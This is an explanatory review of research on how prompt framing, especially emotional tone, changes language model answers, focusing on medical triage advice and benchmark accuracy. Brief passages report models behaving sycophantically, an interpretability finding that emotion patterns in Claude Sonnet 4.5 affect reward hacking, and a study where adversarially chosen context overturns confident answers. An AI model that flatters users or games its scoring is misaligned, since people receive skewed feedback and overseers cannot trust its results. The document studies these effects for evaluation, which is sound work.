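# How prompt framing affects language models in high-stakes use, and how to test for it

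## What prompt framing is and why it can change an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token in the company's own models averages about 3.5 English characters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs that their makers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

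The prompt is the text given to the model. In most products, the user's message is only part of it. The company that runs the product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. These might tell the model to act as a health assistant and keep its replies short. The model processes the system prompt and the user's message together, and its reply depends on both.

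Prompt framing is everything about a request except the facts of the case, including its wording, tone, surrounding context and the form of answer it asks for. If two people have the same symptoms but one describes them calmly and the other in a panic, a language model may give them different advice. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. Their "framing effect" is a change in people's choices when a question presents the same options in positive or negative terms, for example as lives saved or lives lost. *DeFrame* (2026) traces this effect to a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

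Melanie Sclar and colleagues found early on that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Other researchers reported that models wrote differently when prompts included emotional phrases such as "You are happy today". *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) calls this technique emotion prompting.

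Results like these complicate the usual way of measuring a model, which is to score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *State of What Art?* that well-known benchmarks give every model each task through a single instruction template, fixed wording with a gap for the question, so the score describes the model under one framing.

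### One asthma case in five versions

An invented patient with asthma has been wheezing for two days and woke twice last night. She needs her reliever inhaler every four hours and can still speak in full sentences. The neutral baseline prompt states these facts and ends, "Do I need emergency care tonight?" Each variant below changes one layer of the framing.

| Layer | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
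| Layout | Spacing, capitals, lists | The same sentences as a bulleted list, or all in lower case |
| Wording | Synonyms and sentence order | "For two days I've had a wheeze, and last night it woke me twice" |
| Tone | The emotion or attitude the message expresses | "I'm so scared. Please, do I need emergency care tonight??" |
| Claim-bearing context | Someone's opinion about the case | "My friends say it is nothing" |
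| Answer format | The form the reply must take | "Reply with one letter: A, emergency care now; B, a doctor tomorrow; C, stay at home" |

The size of the effect from a seemingly harmless change in layout or wording is hard to predict, and the same change can help one model and hurt a closely related one. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction, one model's average performance fell by 28%, while a larger model from the same family improved by 46%.

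Unlike the other layers, the friends' opinion adds something that a reader could weigh as evidence. *Framing Matters* (2026) similarly distinguishes surface-level framing from contextual influence such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user).

The answer format restricts the reply without changing the patient's story. In free text, a model can recommend seeing a doctor in the morning and add which signs should send the patient to hospital before then, but it can't add this if it must answer with a single letter. A lettered list also looks like an exam question, which may itself affect the answer. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments on format and examples that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers.

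### When a different answer is the right one

A meaning-preserving change is a rewording or reformatting of a prompt that, in the judgement of qualified people, should not alter the right answer. For example, listing a patient's symptoms in bullet points does not change whether they need an ambulance. If the model's answer changes anyway, something has gone wrong.

Other changes may legitimately alter the answer. If the rewording turns "every four hours" into "constantly", it has changed a fact. If the opinion comes from a nurse who listened to the patient's chest an hour ago, it reports an observation that a sensible adviser would use. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that different responses are not evidence of failure when two paraphrases might reasonably be read differently.

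Tone is harder to judge. A frightened sentence usually adds no clinical fact, but severe breathlessness makes people agitated, so a doctor might reasonably take some notice of panic in an asthma patient. Tone may also change the style of a good reply, because a terrified person needs short instructions and perhaps some reassurance. But the recommended action should stay the same if the facts do.

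One way to judge whether a rewritten medical case is still the same case is to ask physicians. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote medical cases in a more colourful or more uncertain tone and collected physicians' recommendations on the original and rewritten versions, never showing one physician two versions of the same case. Where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, they separately checked whether the models' recommendations did too. This method avoids having to prove that a rewrite is clinically irrelevant. It also replaces the test author's own opinion of what counts as "the same case", which is the weakest point of many framing experiments. However, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, two versions can differ in ways that matter and still get the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

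### How framing reaches the answer

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Together AI, a company that hosts models, gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which most of the probability falls on "Paris" and a little on "Lyon", "Marseille" and other tokens. The program then samples, which means it draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one.

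Language models sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and an answer that changes after a rewording may have changed by chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement, attributes the remaining variation to causes such as the way a provider groups requests into batches. According to Real Python, some recent reasoning models reject any temperature other than the default.

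Chance does not explain every difference between answers, though. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank 20 genes from a borderline set. For some models, two similarly worded prompts produced lists with very little overlap, even though each prompt's list was highly stable across repeated runs. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may be a legitimate response to a different instruction.

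Framing can change an answer because every token of the prompt enters the model's calculation. Adding "I'm so scared" changes the numbers inside the model, which change the probabilities of its possible answers. Nothing in the basic design separates the facts of a case from how they are told. Training can teach a model to give tone little weight when judging how urgent a case is, but the basic design doesn't ensure this.

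Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out part of this mathematically. They represent a prompt at a given layer of the model by a vector of numbers, h. For two prompts with the same meaning, Δh is the difference between their vectors. If that difference is small, the following limit holds approximately for the log-probability of the right answer:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

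The first factor on the right measures how steeply the log-probability responds to small changes in h. The second is the distance between the two prompts inside the model. Liu and Chu found that in language models, this distance grows through the layers even when the prompts have the same meaning. In Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, it rose from near zero in the early layers to about 70. In an image classifier, by contrast, the distance between pictures of the same kind of object shrinks through most of the network. In most of the language models Liu and Chu tested, the template around a question also explained more of the variation in the raw token scores than the question did.

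A high limit allows a large difference in the answer but doesn't guarantee one, and an approximation meant for small changes seems unreliable at a distance of 70. Liu and Chu provided better evidence when they forced the two vectors to coincide at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to wording. All their models had four billion parameters or fewer, so the numbers are weak evidence about current commercial systems. But larger models have the same general problem. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) list prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persisted across all those generations of OpenAI's models.

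Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that correspond to 171 emotion words. The patterns responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one test, the messages differed only in the dose of a painkiller the user had taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). When the researchers artificially strengthened such patterns, the model's choices between pairs of activities changed.

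These experiments make it plausible that a frightened tone and a reported dangerous dose affect some of the same processes inside a model. If so, fearful wording could change how urgent the model judges a situation to be, even when the facts stay the same. However, the experiments did not measure medical advice, and artificial stimulation is a cruder intervention than a worried sentence.

### A clear case and a borderline case

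The effect of such a push depends on the probabilities the model starts with. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model has two options, "emergency" and "not an emergency". If p is the probability of "emergency", its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals the difference between the model's raw scores for the two options. Suppose also that a dismissive tone lowers these log-odds by 0.5 in every case.

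| Patient | Log-odds, neutral | Log-odds, dismissive | Probability of "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case: cannot finish a sentence | 4.0 | 3.5 | 98.2% → 97.1% |
| Borderline case: speaks in full sentences | 0.2 | −0.3 | 55% → 43% |

The change in tone shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both rows. If the system always gives the likelier answer, the first patient is told "emergency" under either tone, while the second patient's advice reverses when the tone changes. The effects differ because a small change in log-odds moves the probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times that change. This factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.018 at 98.2%, or about fourteen times smaller.

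Changing a prompt's tone should have a large effect on a model's borderline judgements but little effect on its answers to exam questions it reliably gets right. An evaluator who tests only such exam questions could conclude that tone is harmless.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found this pattern with a different kind of change. They tested six open models on French questions after removing accents and apostrophes or adding typing errors. At the stronger setting, average accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, but the answers that went from right to wrong were concentrated among questions where the model's top two options had been close before the edits. This supports the arithmetic but doesn't settle how tone affects answers, because the edits did not add emotion and every task was multiple choice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*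 (2026) cites similar earlier findings that more confident models answer more consistently across prompts.

The illustration oversimplifies by applying the same push to both patients. In Sadrieh's experiments on four models, the interaction between phrasing and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and one phrasing was rarely best or worst in every case. A tone that lowers urgency for asthma might raise it for chest pain. A model's confidence in its answer also offers limited protection, because *JevOut* (2026) shows that surrounding text chosen to change a decision can overturn many answers that the model initially gave a high probability.

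### Why high-stakes use is different

A shift like this does little harm in casual use, because someone who dislikes a draft of a wedding speech can ask for another. But the woman with asthma may ask once and act on the reply within the hour, and she has no way of knowing that rewording her question would have changed the advice.

The possible errors in her case also have different consequences. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case calls for, which could leave her at home during a severe attack. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than she needs, so she spends a night in a waiting room and takes a clinician's time from someone else. Two framings can lower accuracy by the same amount but have quite different consequences. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore count harm separately from "overburden", their term for unnecessary escalation.

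Developers and researchers tend to write test prompts at a desk, in complete sentences, with the relevant facts in order. Patients vary widely in how they write, and people in the middle of an emergency are probably the least likely to sound like a test author. NAAIMES advises evaluators to match the prompt format and style of interaction closely to real use, and for a health service that has to include users who are frightened, angry or inclined to play things down. A man who jokes about his symptoms will probably joke about them next time too, so the effects of such habits do not average out over time for the people who have them.

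Small framing effects matter when a model answers many messages. If a change in framing lowers accuracy by one percentage point, a million messages will produce 10,000 more wrong answers. The number of answers that change can be much larger, because some improve while others get worse. If 3% go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by one point, but 50,000 answers have changed.

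## Tone and accuracy on questions with a known answer

The simplest way to measure the effect of tone is to take questions with an agreed answer, add an emotional sentence to each one, and count how many the model gets right. Early experiments reported large gains. Later ones, with more questions and newer models, have mostly found that average accuracy changes by a point or two in either direction. A few small models, however, lose around ten points when a prompt contains threats or heavy flattery.

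### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" or "You'd better be sure" to the end of an ordinary prompt. They tested eleven such sentences, inspired by psychological theories of motivation, on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 45 tasks. Of these tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple language tasks, and 21 came from the harder BIG-Bench.

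Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. Both figures describe the best-scoring sentence. The average sentence did much less, as their results for human-written prompts without worked examples show:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction (accuracy, %) | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
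| BIG-Bench (0 = guessing, 100 = human expert) | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Picking the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores produces an apparent gain even if none of them works. Suppose none of the sentences has any effect, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the eleven scores will still exceed the true score by about three points on average.

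The 115% figure is also an average of two very different relative gains on BIG-Bench, 17% and 213%. The best sentence raised the score of human-written prompts by 17%. Li and colleagues also tested prompts generated by another program, whose score rose from 2.39 to 7.47 out of 100, a gain of 213%. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from a five-point improvement on prompts that barely beat guessing.

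The sentence that did best on BIG-Bench was also the least purely emotional, because it mentioned the user's career but also asked the model for a confidence score and the main reasons for its answer. Asking for reasons can change accuracy by itself. The effect also varied by model. Averaged over all eleven sentences, the open model Vicuna gained 5.7 points on Instruction Induction, while GPT-4 lost 1.8.

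In a separate part of the study, 106 people rated GPT-4's free-text answers to 30 questions. Their ratings were 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional sentence. The emotional prompts did worse on two questions, and in one of those answers GPT-4 used words such as "completely" and "will not" where its answer to the ordinary prompt had said "generally". Li and colleagues suspected that phrases like "You'd better be sure" had encouraged the firmer language. For someone seeking medical or legal advice, the loss of a justified qualifier like "generally" could matter more than a small change in accuracy.

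A follow-up, *NegativePrompt* (2024), presented negative emotional sentences as another way to improve performance. Combining several sentences from the same psychological theory generally did not improve performance further.

### Larger tests of emotional wording

In 2026, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues published the largest direct retest, *Sticks and Stones*. They point out that the original 8% and 115% were based on only 13 to 20 test items, so a single answer could move the score by five points or more. They used between 200 and 1,319 items for each comparison and tested every framing on the same items, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

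The researchers wrote down four hypotheses before collecting 28,000 answers from five frontier models on four reasoning benchmarks. Of these answers, 12,000 followed a positive framing, 12,000 a negative one and 4,000 a neutral baseline. The positive and negative framings came in three intensities.

The models answered 88.9% of the neutral prompts correctly. Their accuracy under positive and negative framings differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. On average, whether a prompt was pleasant or hostile made almost no difference to accuracy.

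Both kinds of framing scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral. If tone had no effect, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be about 0.02. Correcting for testing several hypotheses raised the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A 1.3-point gap with an uncorrected p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.4 points, so a small loss of accuracy is still quite plausible, but a gain as large as the one Li and colleagues reported is not.

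In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the user expresses an emotion. For each question, GPT-4o generated sentences of five to eight words expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They placed one sentence before each question and tested three open models on six benchmarks, covering arithmetic, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

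Accuracy stayed close to the neutral baseline in most combinations of model, task and emotion. The fullest figures are for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and cover four models. Three stayed within half a point of their baseline under every emotion. The fourth, GPT-OSS, lost up to 1.8 points, with the largest drop under anger. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference.

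Paraphrasing the problem had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the less familiar wording. However, a paraphrase of an arithmetic problem can easily lose a number or a condition, and an answer marked wrong may then be right for the new problem. The comparison still suggests that an evaluator who varies only the emotional tone will miss much of a model's sensitivity to wording.

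On medical exam questions, the changes in accuracy were small and did not consistently grow as the emotion in the prompt became stronger. The researchers compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions.

They also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, to check whether GPT-4o's sentences were unrepresentative. Qwen3-14B, the only model tested, scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. But the researchers could mark only 219 of the questions, so the test could not detect small differences, as each question is worth almost half a percentage point. Both kinds of sentence were also reactions to an exam question and don't sound like a person describing their own symptoms. For example, one student wrote "I'm really worried about this medical situation".

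Promising to pay models for correct answers had no detectable effect on their accuracy either. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each wording. The models had plenty of room to improve on the hardest tasks, solving only 25% of the Sudokus on average.

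### Why studies of rudeness disagree

People have drawn opposite lessons from research on politeness. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) compared eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and concluded that impolite prompts often reduce performance. The English prompts ranged from "Could you please" to an insult, but they also differed in how firmly they stated the instructions. One of the ruder versions used "You must" and "You cannot", while the politest used "Please feel free to" and "You don't need to". Some of the effect may therefore have come from how clear the instructions were rather than how polite they were.

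In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They asked it 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. Accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, which began with remarks such as "I know you are not smart, but try this."

A gap of four percentage points on 50 questions is a difference of two correct answers. Dobariya and Kumar obtained very small p-values because they treated ten reruns of the same 50 questions as their sample. Reruns can show that a gap is stable on those questions, but not that it would appear on different ones. If the sample is the 50 questions, a net change of two answers gives a p-value of at least 0.5, which is no evidence of a general effect.

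Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50-question test on GPT-4o again in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, and the gap nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. Neutral prompts, which had come in the middle the first time, now had the lowest accuracy, at 80.4%.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. Of their 54 comparisons between pairs of tones within single subjects, only four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law, with differences of about two to three points. Neutral prompts did better in all four, against very rude prompts in three and very polite prompts in one. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and about three of 54 would pass the usual threshold by chance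 alone. When they pooled the subjects, the differences shrank to two points or less, though Llama still did slightly but significantly worse with rude prompts on the humanities questions.

The effect of tone can persist with more questions, though. In their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tested 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They added two extreme tones, flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("I will destroy you"). The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

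| Model | Neutral | Polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 71.2 |

Tone barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. These drops are too large to dismiss, unlike a difference of two questions out of 50. Flash Lite gave essentially identical answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its results question by question, and its 10-point drop remained highly significant after correction.

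The choice of model therefore explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite are small, inexpensive models, while Joshi and colleagues tested frontier models and pooled their results. A company that chooses a cheap model for a busy service can't assume that a reassuring average from larger models applies to that model.

The effect of tone also depends on how difficult the questions are. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone on the 50-question set, so it appeared unaffected by tone. On the harder MMLU questions, its score fell 11 points when the prompts were threatening. This is consistent with the arithmetic of clear and borderline cases.

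The effect of tone may also depend on the type of task. Zhao and colleagues found the widest spread of effects on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. An angry or frightened sentence before such a question could easily affect how the model interprets the people in it, whereas it is irrelevant to an arithmetic problem. Even on SocialIQA, no emotion was consistently the best, and one that helped one model could hurt another. Cai and colleagues similarly found their few significant differences outside the sciences, but with so few, the pattern may be due to chance.

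### Opposite effects that cancel

Average accuracy can stay the same while the answers to individual questions change a great deal. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) provide unusually detailed evidence of this in *Prompting Science Report 1* because they asked every question 100 times under each wording. They compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" with prompts that began "I order you to answer the following question" on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

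GPT-4o performed about equally well with both wordings across the whole set of questions, but its accuracy on individual questions could differ greatly. Its chance of answering one question correctly was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and its chance on another question was 63 points higher with the other.

With 198 questions, some large differences will occur by chance, and Meincke and colleagues did not correct for this in their list of the 20 largest. But 17 of the 20 remain significant after a strict correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.00025 for each question. Most of these effects on individual questions are therefore real, though nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit from "please".

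If the average effect across many questions is near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, then adding the same emotional sentence to every prompt is not a worthwhile way to raise accuracy on that kind of test. The tone is also unlikely to cause a large, widespread drop in accuracy for the models and questions in the sample.

Tone may change individual answers even when the total score stays about the same. To find those changes, an evaluator has to compare results question by question as well as comparing totals.

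Tone might also affect more than accuracy. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* describes an experiment that graded responses for accuracy, depth, coherence and other qualities. Neutral prompts generally gave the most reliable results, while supportive and especially threatening ones made quality more variable. Tone can also have a different effect on how urgently a model tells someone to seek help, which a multiple-choice exam does not test.

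### Choosing an emotion for each question

If "please" improves accuracy on some questions and an order improves it on others, a program might learn which wording to use for each. Zhao and colleagues tried this with emotions in a system called EmotionRL. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the question and chooses one of the six emotions. The system then adds the matching sentence to the prompt and sends the prompt to the language model once.

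To train the network, the researchers first ran every training question under all six emotions and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. The network then learned to favour those emotions. For a question i and an emotion k, its training target was the weight

w(i, k) = exp(r(i, k) − r̄(i)) / Σⱼ exp(r(i, j) − r̄(i))

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average over the six emotions. An emotion that led to the right answer therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that did not. If the model gets a question right under all six emotions, or wrong under all six, the weights are equal and the network learns nothing from it about which emotion to prefer. Most questions are probably like this, given how little the average accuracy moved.

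On five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average score of the six fixed emotions. That average is a weak baseline, because fixed emotions often did slightly worse than no emotion. EmotionRL also cannot leave a question neutral, which would be the natural choice for most questions. Zhao and colleagues describe the improvements as modest and present them in a chart without exact figures.

Even a reliable gain would be hard to use outside a benchmark. The network needs a large set of questions with known answers, and users' real questions rarely come with them. It is also trained on the mistakes of one particular model, so a developer would have to repeat the process after changing models. The experiment lacks a comparison with six unemotional sentences chosen in the same way, so it is unclear whether any gain comes from the emotion or simply from having varied wordings to choose from.

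### Possible mechanisms

The simplest explanation for small losses in accuracy is distraction, since an emotional sentence adds text unrelated to the question. If distraction is the main cause, praise and threats should do about equal harm, which is what Joshi and colleagues found. They also tested irrelevant text with no emotional content, and the result supported this explanation. They added that test after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

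Distraction explains the small models' results less well. GPT-5-nano lost much more accuracy to threats than to flattery, although the flattering passages were longer. Flash Lite showed the reverse pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better under threat than with a neutral prompt. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how much reasoning a model does, or that threats trigger its safety training. They found that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% across tones. This is consistent with different amounts of processing but does not establish what the model was doing. They call their account speculative, and outsiders cannot inspect these commercial models to check it.

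Sycophancy is another possible explanation. Joshi and colleagues note that it predicts lower accuracy after praise, while a theory based on human stress predicts lower accuracy after threats. Their results rule out an average difference in accuracy of more than about half a point between praise and threats. This is only limited evidence against the sycophancy theory, because praise alone gives the model no opinion about the answer to agree with.

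Sycophancy may show up more clearly when a user asks for feedback. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure sentences to requests for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. GPT-4o mini then compared the responses to each request with and without the added sentence and judged which was more positive. Among sentences written by a model, encouraging ones led to the more positive response in 61% to 73% of comparisons, and insecure ones in 22% to 27%.

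On factual questions, the same study found that accuracy changed by about 2% or less, and the baseline scores varied by more than that between conditions. So a cheerful user may get kinder feedback from a model whose factual accuracy has hardly changed. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-4o mini generated many of the prompts, wrote the responses and judged them, and Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests. A more positive response may also contain the same criticism in a warmer tone.

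Sofroniew and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models process emotion in a way that can affect behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling particular emotions, then used its internal activity on those stories to identify emotion patterns. They report that these patterns influence how often the model is sycophantic and how often it reward hacks, meaning that it exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

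The patterns also seem to follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing at that moment, rather than a lasting mood. This might help explain why a frightened sentence has so little effect on an arithmetic problem, because fear is no longer relevant by the time the model reaches the numbers. In a message from a frightened patient, however, the fear and the symptoms are part of the same event, and the model has to judge its urgency.

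## Tone and medical recommendations

Emotional wording has almost no average effect on how well models answer medical exam questions, which usually ask for a diagnosis or a treatment. But people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms often want to know what to do next. Researchers who test this kind of advice find larger effects of tone, although the size varies greatly between models and some published figures shrink under a fairer comparison.

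Much of the evidence comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which asks three yes-or-no questions about each patient:

- Manage: should the patient look after the problem at home?
- Visit: should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care centre or emergency department?
- Resource: does the patient need a test, a scan, a specialist referral or some other medical resource?

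The answer to all three questions can be yes. Gourabathina and colleagues gave their physicians a worked example in which a woman taking an immunotherapy drug for advanced melanoma wakes with painful knees and wrists. The suggested answers are that she can take a painkiller at home, should see her cancer team and may need further tests, though another doctor could reasonably leave out the tests.

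These questions call for judgement because the answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on what is probably wrong. Let p be the probability that a patient needs to be seen, M the cost of missing someone who does, and U the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient to a clinic has an expected cost of (1 − p)U, and keeping them at home has an expected cost of pM. A visit is the better choice when

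p > U / (U + M)

If missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for recommending a visit is a 10% chance that the patient needs care. Two advisers could agree that a patient's chance is 15% and still disagree about the visit, because one uses a threshold of 10% and the other 20%. A language model's advice implies some threshold even if the model doesn't calculate one. Tone could change the advice by shifting either the threshold or the model's estimate of the risk.

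### Five models and ten physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, compares five models with practising physicians on these questions. The benchmark contains 6,232 scenarios, each a version of a case from one of four datasets: health questions posted on Reddit (AskDocs), cancer patients' messages with a summary of their records (OncQA), short clinical reasoning tests, and exam-style descriptions of patients. The models gave 226,191 responses, and the physicians supplied 7,356 annotations covering 2,454 of the scenarios.

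GPT-4o wrote the variants. For the "colorful" tone, it was instructed to add a few intensifiers such as "really" or "very", without capitals or words like "URGENT". For the "uncertain" tone, it added hedges such as "I think", "maybe" or "a bit". In one example, a 28-year-old woman's arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The colorful version adds only the word "really", and the uncertain one changes "Should I be worried?!" to "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" Both changes are mild, and neither version sounds panicked. Two other variants swapped or removed the patient's gender.

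Three of the ten physicians read each version of a case. The majority view of the three who read the original became the reference answer for all variants of that case. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted as its response.

On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the reference answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. The physicians' figure is probably too high, because each physician was one of the three people whose votes set the reference answer. Always giving the more common answer would score about 84% or 85%.

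The colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, never lost more than 3.6 points, but its baseline accuracy was only 74.2%, so a model can be fairly insensitive to tone and still give poor advice.

The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often widened this gap. But a hesitant tone could lead the models to recommend either more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message became more hesitant, all five models switched to recommending tests or other resources, which the physicians thought unnecessary. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. After a hesitant rewrite, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and further tests, although the physicians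 still wanted both.

### How much of the drop comes from tone

Subtracting the 10.1-point drop from the 91.7% baseline would combine figures from different sets of patients. The baseline covers all four datasets, but tone variants exist only for AskDocs and OncQA, the two that contain patients' messages.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten points on both of those datasets, from 89.9% to 79.8% on AskDocs and from 90.8% to 80.5% on OncQA. The physicians' accuracy also fell, by about five points on each, so GPT-4o lost only about five points more than they did.

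A stricter comparison uses only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Gourabathina and colleagues' overall figures for these cases combine the gender and tone variants, so the last two columns below are averages of their separate results for each tone across the three questions. All figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Gender and tone pooled | Colourful only | Uncertain only |
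|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −14.8 | −16.2 |

The analysis includes only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer to both versions, so the physicians' accuracy could hardly change. Their steady results in this table are therefore not evidence that they ignore tone. The models' results are more informative because their answers did not affect which cases were included.

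GPT-4o lost the most accuracy on the question of whether the patient needed a visit. Under the colourful tone, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.8% on 197 cases, a net loss of 16 correct answers. Under the uncertain tone, the loss was 19 correct answers on 202 cases.

The experiment has no neutral rewrite, in which GPT-4o rewords the message without changing its tone, so it is hard to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of rewriting itself. The gender variants offer a rough substitute. With these variants, on cases where the physicians' majority did not change, GPT-4o lost just under two points on average, Qwen about ten and DeepSeek about 15. DeepSeek therefore did no worse after a change of tone than after a change of pronouns, and much of Qwen's loss may have little to do with emotion. Tone itself does seem to affect GPT-4o, with a loss of perhaps three to six points.

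All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so as of late 2026 their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The method would work just as well on newer models.

### Earlier experiments with patient messages

The same group had published a related experiment a year earlier, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025). They altered patients' messages in nine ways, including colourful and uncertain language, typing errors, extra spaces and all-lowercase text. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

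This experiment has a useful control that the 2026 one lacks. The researchers measured the flip rate (the share of cases whose answer changed) and subtracted the noise floor (the flip rate when they reran the original message). The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for four of the changes.

| Change to the message | Manage | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
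| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Colourful language had the largest effect of all nine changes on whether the models told patients to stay at home. But extra spaces, which carry no emotion, had about half as much effect.

The changes also tended to reduce the care recommended. Wrongly advising patients to manage at home was 5.9 percentage points more common after a colourful rewrite than on a plain rerun. But overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that other answers improved by about as much.

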